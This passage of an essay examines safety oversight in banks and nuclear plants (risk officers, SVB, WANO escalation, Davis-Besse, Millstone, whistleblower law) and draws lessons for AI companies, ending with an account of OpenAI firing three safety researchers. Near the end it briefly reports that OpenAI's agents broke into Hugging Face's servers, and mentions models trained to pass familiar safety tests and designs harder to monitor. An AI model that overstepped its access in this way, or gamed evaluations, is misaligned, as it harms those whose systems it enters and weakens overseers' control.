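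The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Pernell and colleagues compared banks with and without a risk officer, while Ellul and Yerramilli measured the strength of the whole risk function, including the board's part in it. An officer whose job is to find more profitable risks could raise a bank's risk, and a higher rank would make that officer more effective at it. The officer's instructions and bonus therefore matter at least as much as the title. Similarly, a head of safety whose bonus depends on releasing models on schedule could raise an AI lab's risk.

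### When the law requires an officer

The Federal Reserve's rules under the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act, Congress's main response to the crisis, required bank holding companies with at least $50 billion in assets to appoint a chief risk officer by January 2015. The officer had to have experience in assessing risk and report directly to the chief executive and the board's risk committee. Companies with at least $10 billion in assets had to have such a committee, with an independent chair and at least four meetings a year. A 2018 law raised the committee threshold to $50 billion, and in 2019 the Fed raised the officer threshold to $100 billion.

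The double reporting line is a compromise. It guarantees the officer access to the directors, but the officer still reports to the chief executive. Aebi and colleagues' results don't show which matters more in practice.

A reporting line also gives little protection if the chief executive can dismiss the risk officer at will. In 2014 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued guidelines requiring a large bank's board or risk committee to approve the removal of its top risk executive. Under the European Union's Capital Requirements Directive of 2013, a bank may not remove its head of risk management without prior approval from the directors who oversee its executives, and the head of risk must have direct access to those directors. A revision that member states had to apply from January 2026 keeps this protection. Requiring the directors' approval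 helps only if they are willing to disagree with the chief executive. Lehman's board supported the bank's growth strategy and might well have agreed to replace its risk officer.

The American rules also gave economists something close to an experiment, because they forced some banks to appoint officers that they had not chosen to have. Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, used data on 94 banks from 2005 to 2015. They compared the change in risk at the banks that had to comply with the change at similar banks that already did:

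effect = (risk after − risk before at forced banks) − (risk after − risk before at other banks)

Subtracting the second change removes anything that affected both groups, such as the end of the crisis. Risk fell at both groups, but it fell less at the banks that had to appoint an officer, which was the opposite of what Congress wanted. The difference was 23 percent of the typical bank's risk.

This is weak evidence that the officers did harm. Only four banks had to appoint one, compared with 19 that already had one. Risk at the 19 had risen more during the crisis, so it had further to fall afterward, and the difference disappeared when Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2023) left out 2008 and 2009. They also wanted to compare banks just above and just below the $50 billion line, but there were too few.

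The published version, *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk* (2024), finds no evidence that either the officer or the committee affected risk. The sample for the committee is better, with 14 banks that were forced to have one and 38 others. Four banks are too few to show that the officer requirement was useless.

*Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?*, by the economist René Stulz and three colleagues, also reports that banks forced to create a risk committee did not become less risky. Banks that had set one up voluntarily did have lower risk, especially if its members knew a lot about risk. The researchers' interviews suggested that the committees monitor managers rather than just approve their proposals. (One of the four researchers chairs a bank's board, so they are not entirely neutral.) An earlier version of the paper, by Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2022), argues that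 a committee can benefit shareholders even if it doesn't reduce risk.

Other recent work is more indirect. *Lending and risk controls for BHCs after the Dodd–Frank act* (Degl'Innocenti, Zhou and Zhou, 2023) suggests that risk functions at complex banks may have become weaker and less independent after the Act, even as the formal requirements grew. But *Regulatory Burden and Bank Risk* (Chronopoulos, Wilson and Yilmaz, 2022) found that risk rose at large banks after the 2018 law freed them from some of the rules, so the rules as a whole may have been limiting risk. Because the law relaxed several requirements at once, the study can't isolate the effect of the requirements on risk officers.

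These studies suggest that a risk function works better at a bank that wants one. That is partly because the banks that want one tend to be cautious already. It is still bad news for regulators, since the banks that most need a strong risk officer are the least likely to want one. A law that only required each AI company to appoint a chief safety officer would probably disappoint for the same reason.

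### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank had no permanent chief risk officer for about eight months of 2022. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds while interest rates were low. The bonds lost value when rates rose in 2022. Depositors rushed to withdraw their money in March 2023, and regulators closed the bank on March 10.

ThinkAdvisor's *SVB Had No Chief Risk Officer for Months* (2023) reports that SVB lacked a chief risk officer for most of 2022, which the bank revealed in a filing a week before it failed. SVB began talks with its risk officer, Laura Izurieta, about her departure early that year. She stepped down on April 29 and moved to a mostly advisory role, which included helping to find a successor. According to Insurance Journal's *SVB’s Lack of Risk Officer Emerges as Focus in Fed Probe* (2023), Kim Olson took over in December and worked from New York,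 while most of the other senior executives were on the other side of the country.

The vacancy in 2022 doesn't fully explain SVB's collapse, because the bank had bought most of the bonds in 2020 and 2021, when Izurieta was still in the job. But the vacancy could have affected how the bank responded to rising rates. Rates had only begun to rise by April 2022, and SVB could still have sold bonds or bought protection against higher rates at a smaller loss than it later suffered. For most of the year, it had no permanent executive whose main job was to insist on this.

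A bank can survive a vacancy in the risk officer's post. JPMorgan Chase's risk officer retired shortly before the financial crisis, and American Banker reported that the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, was filling in. JPMorgan came through the crisis better than most of its competitors. It also had one of the highest scores in Ellul and Yerramilli's study, so it probably had strong risk staff below the vacant post. Still, few banks should copy this, because a chief executive who doubles as risk officer has no separate risk officer to check his decisions.

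The vacancy at SVB looks more like a symptom of poor risk management than a cause of it. The Federal Reserve Board (2023) concluded in its review of the failure that the bank's directors and managers had failed to manage their risks. In 2022, SVB also changed the assumptions in its model of interest-rate risk, which lowered the measured risk without changing the actual risk. Lehman had done much the same with its risk limit. A bank willing to make such changes may be slow to hire a risk officer who would oppose them.

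The Fed's supervisors were supposed to catch such a failure, and SVB was far above the size at which the rules required a risk officer. But the review found that the supervisors did not fully appreciate the bank's weaknesses as it grew, and did too little about those they identified. When SVB failed, it had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings, about three times the average for similar banks.

Accounts differ on why. The review partly blamed a Fed policy change that had lowered standards and made supervision less effective. Bankregblog, in *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, called this conclusion interesting but nebulous. A witness before the House Oversight Committee (2023) argued that supervisors already had considerable powers but had used them on the wrong things. In this view, bank examination had come to resemble management consulting, and examiners needed to focus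 on the basic financial risks that sank SVB. The number of open warnings somewhat supports this view, because a bank with 31 problems to fix can work on the easy ones first.

The vacancy was at least easy to see. A supervisor could have set a deadline for hiring someone and barred SVB from loosening any risk limit or changing its risk models until the post was filled. An AI company could similarly commit to making no changes to its danger thresholds while it has no head of safety.

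## Writing the mandate and the escalation route: nuclear power

Forcing a bank to appoint a risk officer seems to achieve little, probably in part because the appointment alone doesn't establish what the officer may inspect or where to take a warning that a manager ignores. Nuclear operators have written these things down in more detail than banks or NASA. They have good reason to, because a reactor earns nothing while it is off, so its managers want to restart it.

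### Two kinds of independence

A draft revision of *Safety of Nuclear Power Plants*, a standard from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), contains two independence requirements that people often confuse. A nuclear regulator must be independent of the companies it regulates, and a plant's own overseers must be independent of the managers responsible for producing electricity.

A plant can meet one requirement and fail the other, for example if its regulator is independent but its internal oversight team works for the production manager. A regulator acts for the public, while internal overseers inform the company's directors and senior managers, who can deal with a problem long before it becomes a legal violation. An AI company therefore doesn't answer a question about its internal safety staff by pointing to its outside evaluators.

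Since 1970, the United States has required quality assurance staff to be independent within their company, under rules known as Appendix B. The first criterion requires that these staff have enough authority and freedom to find problems, recommend or provide solutions, and check that the solutions work. They must report high enough in the company to have "sufficient independence from cost and schedule when opposed to safety considerations". CustomsMobile, a website that republishes federal regulations, still had this wording in August 2026.

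Appendix B is legally binding but fairly narrow in scope. It mainly concerns whether people did safety-related work correctly, and it lets each company decide how senior a manager its quality assurance staff must report to.

The IAEA's draft, which the agency has sent to member states for comment, is broader. It requires operators to have independent oversight with written objectives, authority and reporting lines. The overseers must give senior managers a comprehensive view of the plant's performance, and the operator must regularly assess the overseers. The operator must also set up safety committees and consider including outside experts. The IAEA can't enforce these requirements on a plant, so they matter only where national regulators adopt them.

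Britain achieves a similar result less directly. A standard condition of nuclear site licenses requires adequate management systems. According to the Safety Directors Forum, the industry generally takes this to include some checks independent of line management. British regulators expect an oversight function, or an equivalent, even where no law requires one.

### What goes into the mandate

The Safety Directors Forum's guide, which it last updated in March 2025, is voluntary and sets no minimum standard. But the Office for Nuclear Regulation refers to it in its technical guidance and encourages operators to use it. Much of it would work at a company outside the nuclear industry.

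An operator should start with a mandate, a document that states the oversight function's purpose, scope, authority and methods. A safety director can draft it, but the chair of the board, the chief executive or someone of similar rank should endorse it. The endorsement also commits the company to providing enough staff, which makes it harder to give the team a broad mandate and too few people to carry it out.

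The mandate should cover much more than the reactor. The Forum includes funding decisions that could affect safety, reorganizations, and "soft projects" such as a new computer system that might lose track of who is qualified for which job. It also includes the quality of the plant's leaders, though it admits that criticizing them can be risky. An equivalent mandate at an AI company would cover a cut in the safety team's computing budget as well as the release of a model.

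Assessors should choose their own subjects without pressure from the business. They should be free to go anywhere, speak to anyone and look at anything they need. The company must put any off-limits areas in writing, with approval at the same level as the mandate. This rule stops a project manager from turning assessors away by calling the work confidential. An AI company that hides its most advanced research from most of its staff needs a rule like this.

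The assessors should report outside operations wherever possible, for example through a safety director. The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), to which nearly all nuclear operators belong, goes further. Its guideline *Independent Oversight* (2018) recommends a direct line to the board or the company's most senior officers, so that the managers under review can't alter the message.

Findings can still be toned down as they move up the organisation. The Forum wants line managers to see draft reports, comment on them and discuss any disagreements before the assessors issue the final version. This is a sensible way to catch factual errors, but it also gives managers a chance to negotiate. Keeping the first draft on file would let an auditor see what changed.

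The mandate should let assessors go directly to the chief executive or a named board member with disputes that the normal chain can't settle. The Forum calls this a "highly unusual event", which could make assessors feel that escalating is an admission of failure. WANO takes a healthier view and counts a lack of escalation, and even a lack of disagreement, among the warning signs of a weak oversight function.

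The team also needs enough competent people. The Forum recommends enough permanent staff to do the basic program of work and to judge the work of outside contractors. It stresses the ability to ask the right questions, which is harder than checking the answers to someone else's. WANO advises against recruiting a plant's assessors from the same plant, because people find it difficult to judge a culture they used to belong to. It suggests bringing in experienced line staff for two to four years and then sending them back. It also treats numerous or long vacancies, like the one at Silicon Valley Bank, as a warning sign.

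Even competent assessors can become predictable, because many work from prepared questions. The Forum warns that a plant may gradually adapt to the questions it knows are coming while other areas get worse. AI developers have the same problem when they train models that do well on familiar safety tests.

Finally, assessors may advise but must not take part in the process they oversee. Under WANO's strict interpretation, assessors attend management meetings as observers and may give advice if asked, but should not offer solutions. Appendix B, by contrast, expressly allows quality assurance staff to provide solutions.

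An assessor who designs a repair will later have to judge their own work, but a rule against offering solutions wastes the knowledge of people who may understand the problem best. A reasonable compromise is for the assessor to state what a repair must achieve and for the line organisation to work out how.

### Concurrence in practice

A manager can ask the oversight function for concurrence on decisions that need more than general inspections, such as restarting a reactor, approving a safety case or making a major change to the plant. The two sides first agree on the purpose of the review and the date of the report. The assessors then inspect the plant, read the supporting documents and sort their findings by importance.

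In the Forum's suggested scheme, an "issue or reservation" is serious enough that the assessors cannot concur until it is resolved. An "observation" is a weakness that the line should fix but that does not block concurrence, and a "comment" is minor. The final report must state clearly whether the assessors support the decision and, if not, why.

The manager still makes the decision and is responsible for it, much like a program manager under NASA's technical authority. The manager controls the plant and often knows of problems that would take an assessor weeks to find. If the assessor's signature also transferred the blame, the manager would have less reason to look for those problems, and the assessor would lose the independence needed to review the decision later. The IAEA's draft likewise gives the operating organization the prime responsibility for safety and makes oversight a check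 on how it carries out that responsibility.

A more practical weakness of concurrence is that managers usually have to ask for it. A manager who expects an awkward answer may decide that a change is too small to need a review. The company should therefore list in advance which decisions require concurrence. It should also set aside enough time for the review, since a report due the evening before a restart puts the assessors under heavy pressure to agree.

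An AI company's list would presumably include starting a large training run, giving staff access to a new model and releasing it to the public. It should also include decisions to postpone or drop a safety test, which are easy to forget because nothing seems to happen.

### An objection to a restart

If the assessors don't concur and the manager wants to go ahead anyway, the assessors need somewhere to take the dispute. WANO's guideline has a procedure with two main stages. Elevation is a formal letter to the line manager that expresses concern about an unresolved problem and requests a plan of action. Escalation is a formal letter to someone more senior.

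Suppose a reactor is due to restart on Friday after refueling. One of its emergency cooling pumps failed a test, failed again with a new seal, and then passed with a third. Nobody knows what damaged the first two seals. An assessor thinks the plant should not restart until somebody finds out.

| Step | Who receives the objection | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Maintenance manager | The assessor explains the concern and records it in the plant's system for tracking faults. The manager replies that the pump now works. |
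| Elevation | Maintenance manager, by formal letter | The assessor asks for a written plan. The manager offers to investigate at the next refueling, in 18 months. |
| Escalation, level 1 | Chief nuclear officer, the executive in charge of nuclear safety | The assessor's letter explains why the plan is inadequate. The officer prefers to restart on Friday and investigate later. |
| Escalation, level 2 | Chief executive | The chief executive orders an investigation first. The assessor and the line agree on exit criteria: find the cause, correct it and pass three tests in a row. |
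| Exit | Assessor and line managers | Mechanics find a misaligned shaft and correct it, and the pump passes. The assessor later checks that the repair has lasted. |

If a problem is serious or urgent, WANO allows an assessor to skip the earlier steps and send the first letter straight to the chief nuclear officer or the chief executive. The restart is only days away, so this assessor should probably do that.

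The best feature of WANO's procedure is that the overseers, not the manager, judge whether a reply is adequate, so a manager can't close a matter just by deciding it is settled. On the night before the Challenger launch, by contrast, Mulloy decided that the O-ring dispute belonged at his own level, and it went no further.

WANO also lists typical grounds for escalating, including late replies, inadequate plans, the return of an old problem and a manager's refusal to accept that a problem exists. An assessor can therefore escalate because a reply is a week late, without accusing anyone of recklessness. Exit criteria help the manager because they stop the assessor from continually adding demands.

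But nothing in the procedure stops Friday's restart while the letters go back and forth. WANO suggests that assessors review the line's first response to a significant finding within 90 days, which is fine for a poor training program but too slow for a restart. The company should set a deadline for each reply and decide in advance what happens if someone misses it. The safest rule is to hold any irreversible or dangerous step while an escalation about it is open. An assessor with a weak objection could then delay the restart, but not for long, since the chief executive can settle the matter in an afternoon. A training run can change a model considerably within days, so an AI company would need deadlines measured in hours.

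The procedure also ends with the chief executive, who may be the person most eager to restart. Elsewhere in its guideline, WANO gives the overseers access to the board, so a company could add the board as the last step. After the board, an assessor would have to go outside the company to the regulator, protected by whistleblower rules.

### Davis-Besse

An escalation route is useless if nobody raises an objection. At the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, the operator, FirstEnergy, had a system for tracking faults, a company review board for nuclear safety and quality assurance staff under Appendix B. In March 2002, workers repairing a cracked nozzle on the lid of the reactor vessel found a hole in the steel beside it.

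The hole was roughly seven inches long and five inches wide, and it went through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining, nominally three-eighths of an inch thick, was holding back water at about 2,200 pounds per square inch. The lining was meant to resist corrosion, not to hold that pressure, and it had begun to bulge.

The water in this kind of reactor contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. Some of this water had leaked through cracks in the nozzle, and the acid had been eating away the steel, probably for at least four years. If the lining had burst, cooling water would have poured out of the top of the vessel. Emergency systems should have kept the core covered, but they could have failed. In 2004 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US regulator, estimated the chance of core damage over the year before the shutdown at about 6 in 1,000,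 taking into account other faults it had found at the plant.

Staff had seen many signs of the leak. From 1999, boric acid and rust clogged the filters of the plant's radiation monitors, and by 2001 workers were changing some filters every day or two. A photograph from the 2000 refueling shows rust-colored deposits spilling from openings around the vessel's lid. Engineers blamed leaks from joints higher up, a familiar and less serious problem. The shuttle's O-rings had a very similar history, in which each surprise had a plausible local explanation.

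The lid was also hard to inspect because workers could see it only through small openings near its edge. Managers had considered cutting larger openings since 1990 but had repeatedly put it off. When quality auditors reviewed the work in 2000, they praised the engineers' persistence in cleaning the acid off the lid, although much of it was still there. The auditors would have learned more from looking at the lid, or at the video of it, than they did from the paperwork.

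#### The delayed inspection

In early 2001, another plant found a type of crack that could make a nozzle break off. That August, the NRC asked the plants at greatest risk to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year or justify waiting. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until its next refueling, at the end of March 2002. It based its case partly on earlier inspections, in which boric acid had hidden many of the nozzles from view.

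NRC staff drafted an order to shut the reactor down, then accepted a compromise that let it run until February 16, 2002, 47 days after the original deadline. Most of the hole must have formed before the delay, but the plant operated for those 47 days with only the lining to hold back the water.

The NRC's inspector general, who investigates the agency from within, reported in December 2002 that a wish to spare FirstEnergy the cost had strongly influenced this decision. The report also concluded that the NRC seemed to demand absolute proof of a safety problem before it would close a plant. It should have asked whether it still had reasonable assurance that the plant was safe. The NRC's chairman rejected the criticism and said staff had made the decision on safety grounds.

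Whatever their motives, the staff had little good evidence that the nozzles were sound, and the lack of evidence counted in favor of continued operation. The burden of proof had been reversed in the same way at Thiokol, but here it happened inside a regulator. Both kinds of independence were weaker in practice at Davis-Besse than on paper.

#### What the company and the regulator concluded

FirstEnergy concluded that its managers had focused on production and on doing the minimum that regulations required. In a separate review of quality assurance, it found that the overseers had largely shared the outlook and standards of the plant's staff. They could have objected to the acid on the lid, but they saw it as normal, as everyone else did. The company afterwards appointed a vice president for oversight with access to the board's nuclear committee.

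An NRC task force judged in September 2002 that the damage had been preventable. It found that the company had not given safety problems the attention they needed, and that the NRC had failed to put together information it already had. The NRC later fined FirstEnergy $5.45 million, its largest fine at that time. The reactor stayed off for two years, which cost the company hundreds of millions of dollars. FirstEnergy would have lost far less money if it had cleaned and inspected the lid properly at an earlier refueling, before the acid had eaten so far into the steel.

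A better reporting line alone would probably not have helped, because the quality assurance staff had no objection to report. They lacked a fresh view, which people rotated in from other plants might have provided. Someone new to Davis-Besse would have been more likely to ask why the filters were full of rust. WANO also recommends comparing a plant with the best practice in the industry, whereas a quality audit typically checks whether the plant has followed the rules and its own procedures. A plant can pass such an audit even if its procedures are inadequate.

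The other possible remedy is concurrence. The postponement at Davis-Besse was a decision to keep operating without an important piece of safety evidence, but managers treated it as a scheduling matter to negotiate with the regulator. The Safety Directors Forum lists reviews of whether a facility should keep operating as one use of concurrence. An assessor doing such a review would have had to state in writing that the earlier inspections supported waiting, and might have checked how many nozzles the inspectors had seen.

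### The American overhaul of 2025–2026

In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to revise all its regulations (Executive Order 14300). So far, the resulting rules have not removed the independence requirement in Appendix B. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) describes the first major change to reactor regulations that the NRC finalized under the order. The change lets companies reuse test data from government reactor programs and does not concern internal oversight.

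In July 2026, the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* proposed a larger change, an alternative to Appendix B that applicants who meet certain conditions could choose. This alternative, called Appendix T, would match the strictness of quality assurance to each part's importance for safety, adopt terms and methods from other industries, and end the NRC's oversight of some suppliers. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026) mentions concerns about how well Appendix B fits modern practices. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gives February 26, 2027 as the expected date of the final rule.

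The NRC's summary of Appendix T does not mention independence from cost and schedule. A clause requiring it is the first thing to look for in the final rule, because without one a plant could meet a modern quality standard with assessors who report to the production manager.

Appendix B requires independence for the cases in which cost and safety conflict, or seem to. In a presentation on quality management, the Nuclear Energy Institute (2026), the industry's trade association, describes safety, quality and economics as integrated and "NOT mutually exclusive". This is often true, since a well-maintained reactor breaks down less and earns more. But managers may not act on it. At Davis-Besse, the safer course would also have cost less in the long run, yet managers spent years putting off the larger openings that would have made the lid easier to inspect.

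A second proposal, from September 2026, would change how plants report defects and nonemergency events and would reduce routine recordkeeping. The NRC's list of the main changes, as reproduced in *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026), does not include quality assurance.

The NRC has already gone further in cutting back outside checks. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis, the NRC has approved changes that cut resources for safety inspections by about 38 percent and for security inspections by about 50 percent. In November it announced a rule that narrows the work of its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of independent experts, to new technologies and issues significant for safety. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) quotes the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, as saying that this focuses the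 experts "where it matters most".

That may be a good use of scarce experts, but an old reactor with a familiar design can also be dangerous, as Davis-Besse was. British regulators give a plant more freedom when its internal assessors have earned their trust. If the NRC inspects less without first checking that a plant's own overseers are competent, it will depend more on people whose competence it doesn't know.

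## Protecting staff who object

WANO's escalation procedure starts with a letter from an assessor, and few assessors will write it if they expect to lose their jobs over it. Managers can also make an objector's job much worse without firing them, as happened to two Thiokol engineers after the Challenger accident.

### McDonald and Boisjoly after the accident

Before a Rogers Commission hearing in February 1986, Thiokol's lawyers advised its staff to answer only yes or no and to volunteer nothing. McDonald, Boisjoly and Thompson ignored this advice. A few days later Boisjoly handed a commission member a packet of his internal memos, which upset a company lawyer.

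Boisjoly writes in *Post-Disaster Treatment* that from mid-March Thiokol kept him away from NASA and from the main work of redesigning the joint. Managers told him he was important to the redesign, but other people presented his material to NASA, sometimes after changing it without his knowledge. It took him about a month to be sure he was being isolated. He says that Ed Garrison, the president of Thiokol's aerospace group, ordered the isolation, and he guessed that the company wanted to be able to say he was still its seal redesign coordinator.

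Thiokol also moved McDonald to a job that had no contact with NASA. On May 2, the commission's chairman asked both men what they were now working on. Their answers angered him, and the commission published the testimony.

Congress reacted within two weeks. Edward Markey, a Democratic congressman, introduced a resolution to temporarily ban Thiokol from NASA contracts. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Thiokol Aide Denies Pair Were Punished*, more than 30 Democratic senators wrote a letter of protest and NASA's inspector general opened an investigation. Slade Gorton, the Republican who chaired the Senate's space subcommittee, questioned Garrison in private. Garrison denied that the transfers were a punishment. Thiokol's chairman, Charles Locke, had made that denial harder to believe by telling a reporter that the company did not pay people to "wander around the country gossiping".

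In June, Locke apologized for the remark and gave a House committee a different explanation. McDonald had spoken harshly about NASA, he said, and the company wanted to avoid friction with the agency during the redesign. This may well have been sincere, but moving someone because of what they told investigators is retaliation, even if the company does it to please a customer.

By then McDonald was back in favor, and Locke said that McDonald headed the task force leading the redesign. The Congressional Record Index's *Morton Thiokol, Inc* (1986) lists speeches about Markey's resolution on May 14 and May 20 but no vote. The threat of the resolution was apparently enough to restore McDonald's standing, since Thiokol badly needed NASA's business, although the commission's publicity must also have helped.

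Accounts differ on whether Thiokol promoted McDonald or only reinstated him. KPBS (2021) reports that the company made him vice president and put him in charge of the redesign. Boisjoly says McDonald only got his old job back and did not really run the redesign, while some people who had kept quiet were promoted. McDonald still had the title of director at the June hearing, so any promotion to vice president came later. He stayed at Thiokol until 2001.

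Boisjoly did much worse. Under pressure from Congress, Thiokol restored his contact with NASA, but some colleagues blamed him for damaging the company, and he found the atmosphere unbearable. He went on sick leave in July 1986 and never returned. From January 1987 he lived on disability payments of 60 percent of his salary, which were due to stop after two years.

Both men also had far more help than most objectors can expect. Seven astronauts had died on live television and a presidential commission was investigating, which brought attention that an engineer who prevents an accident does not get. Their employer also depended on government money.

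### The nuclear ban on retaliation

American nuclear workers have had legal protection for decades. An NRC regulation, 10 CFR 50.7, bars plant operators and their contractors from punishing workers for reporting a possible safety violation to the employer or the NRC, for testifying, or for refusing to do something illegal. The ban covers pay and working conditions as well as dismissal, so it could apply to a transfer like McDonald's. The regulation also forbids any employment contract or settlement that would discourage a worker from going to the NRC.

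The NRC can fine the company or act against its license, but it can't give the worker their job back. A worker who wants to be reinstated has to file a complaint with the Department of Labor, normally within 180 days.

The burden of proof is unusually favorable to the worker. The worker must show that raising the concern contributed to the punishment, but not that it was the main reason. The employer then has to show by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same anyway. Courts don't attach a number to this standard, but suppose it means about 75 percent likely. If the evidence makes it 60 percent likely that the company would have fired the worker regardless, the company loses under the nuclear rule, although it would win under the usual civil standard of more likely than not.

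Under the regulation, an operator may still fire a worker who has raised concerns if the operator has a legitimate reason, such as the worker falsifying records. Otherwise, poor workers could protect themselves from dismissal by filing complaints, and managers would soon distrust everyone who filed one.

A ban on retaliation applies only after someone has spoken up and suffered for it, so in May 1996 the NRC issued a policy statement describing a safety-conscious work environment. In such an environment, managers encourage staff to raise concerns, deal with them promptly according to their importance, and tell the person who raised them what happened. The statement is not legally binding, but the NRC can legally require much the same of a plant where workers are afraid to speak up.

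### Millstone

It did so that October at Millstone, a three-reactor plant in Connecticut. George Galatis, an engineer there, had found in 1992 that Millstone was moving all of a reactor's fuel into a storage pool during refueling, although the analysis behind its license assumed a much smaller load. Galatis spent years trying to get the operator, Northeast Utilities, and then the NRC to take this seriously. *Time* magazine put the story on its cover in March 1996, and all three reactors were off by the end of that month.

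An NRC review group found that Millstone had not tolerated dissenting views for at least several years. The NRC then ordered Northeast Utilities to write a plan for handling employees' concerns and preventing retaliation. The company also had to hire an independent, NRC-approved group to oversee the plan until the plant's performance showed that the problem was gone.

Northeast Utilities hired Little Harbor Consultants, which interviewed staff, followed individual complaints and reported to the NRC in public meetings. The company also set up a board of executives to review proposed disciplinary action before managers carried it out. A review is better done before the action than after it, because a manager who has already fired someone has a reputation to defend.

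Two of the reactors restarted, in 1998 and 1999, and the third closed permanently. The NRC ended the outside supervision in 1999. Northeast Utilities could not restart a reactor without the NRC's approval, which depended partly on how the company handled employees' concerns. Each month of delay cost the company a great deal of money, so its executives had a strong financial reason to treat objectors well.

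### Whether the nuclear measures work

Millstone is encouraging, but it is a single case. The plant was also getting new managers and a thorough technical review at the time, so the improvement can't all be credited to the consultants' work.

The enforcement record is harder to interpret. The NRC confirms only a small minority of the retaliation complaints it investigates, which may mean that most are unfounded or that retaliation is hard to prove. The NRC also offers mediation before it investigates, and cases settled that way leave no public finding. The number of concerns workers raise is also ambiguous, because it can rise when a plant gets worse or when staff become less afraid to speak up.

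Later cases show that the ban has not eliminated retaliation. In March 2016, the NRC warned the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a government-owned power company, that operators at its Watts Bar plant were reluctant to raise concerns. In 2020, the NRC proposed to fine TVA $606,942 for retaliating against two employees, which TVA contested. The fine equaled about half an hour of TVA's revenue, so it could hardly deter the company by itself, though the publicity and extra inspections might.

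The protections were also in force at Davis-Besse, where they made no difference because the quality assurance staff had come to see the acid on the reactor lid as normal. Nobody has shown how much the American rules reduce accidents. But they cost very little compared with a reactor, and plant workers can at least take a concern to an inspector knowing that the law protects them.

### What the law offers AI staff

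Most whistleblower laws protect people who report that someone has broken the law. They fit AI poorly because a company can do something very dangerous that no law forbids. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) makes this point with the case of Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns.

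California partly filled this gap with SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including all the leading American labs. The table compares it with the other main rules and with a federal bill.

| Rule | Whom it protects | Which reports | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate |
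| California's general whistleblower law | All employees | Violations of any law | Government, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate |
| EU whistleblower directive, for the AI Act since August 2026 | Current and former workers, contractors, job applicants | Breaches of the AI Act | The company, the authorities, and in some cases the public |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (federal bill of 2025) | Current and former employees, contractors | Violations of federal law, security flaws, or a failure to respond to a serious danger | Federal authorities, Congress, or a manager |

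SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It uses the same burden of proof as the nuclear law. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also give these safety employees a way to report anonymously, send them monthly updates on the investigation, and pass the reports to directors and officers at least every quarter. A director or officer accused in a report does not receive it.

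The narrow definition of a protected employee is a serious weakness. An engineer who works on a product and happens to find a dangerous result may not qualify, and contractors do not. The general law partly makes up for this. SB 53 requires the largest companies to publish a safety framework and follow it, so a company that breaks its framework breaks the law. Any employee in California can therefore report that the company skipped a safety test it had promised, without proving that anyone was in danger.

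The EU rules cover more people and are the only ones in the table that sometimes protect going to the press, for example when the danger is imminent or the authorities have failed to act. The EU's AI Office, which supervises developers of the largest models, has had an anonymous reporting tool since November 2025. But member states implement the directive through their own employment laws, so it would probably be of little use to a researcher employed and fired in San Francisco.

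The federal bill would be a big improvement on SB 53, mainly because it protects people outside the safety team. It would also stop companies from using employment contracts to make staff waive these rights. Its prospects are unclear. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month.

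Company policies can go further than the law. After the Kokotajlo affair, OpenAI released former staff from their promises not to criticize it and later published a policy on raising concerns. In its 2024 safety policy, Anthropic promised staff a way to report violations of that policy anonymously. These commitments are useful, but the company can usually change them and normally judges for itself whether it has kept them.

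### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni around the beginning of October 2026. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI had brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate independently, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR. Wang had co-led the safety cases program.

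OpenAI says it dismissed the three safety researchers for a breach of trust. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), it said a thorough investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, but it has not published the details.

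The three dispute this. Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. In their letter, Korbak and colleagues argue that the investigation was unprecedented and that OpenAI was still developing its policies while it was under way.

Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable, which means keeping their written reasoning readable enough for people to spot misbehavior. According to the letter, board members and senior executives knew about this work, and Balesni removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

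OpenAI had given Wang access to an executive's email for recruiting. She says she asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but they didn't. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes. The three also deny leaking information to the press about a model design that is harder to monitor, and they say nobody at OpenAI asked them about a board-level memo they are rumored to have shared.

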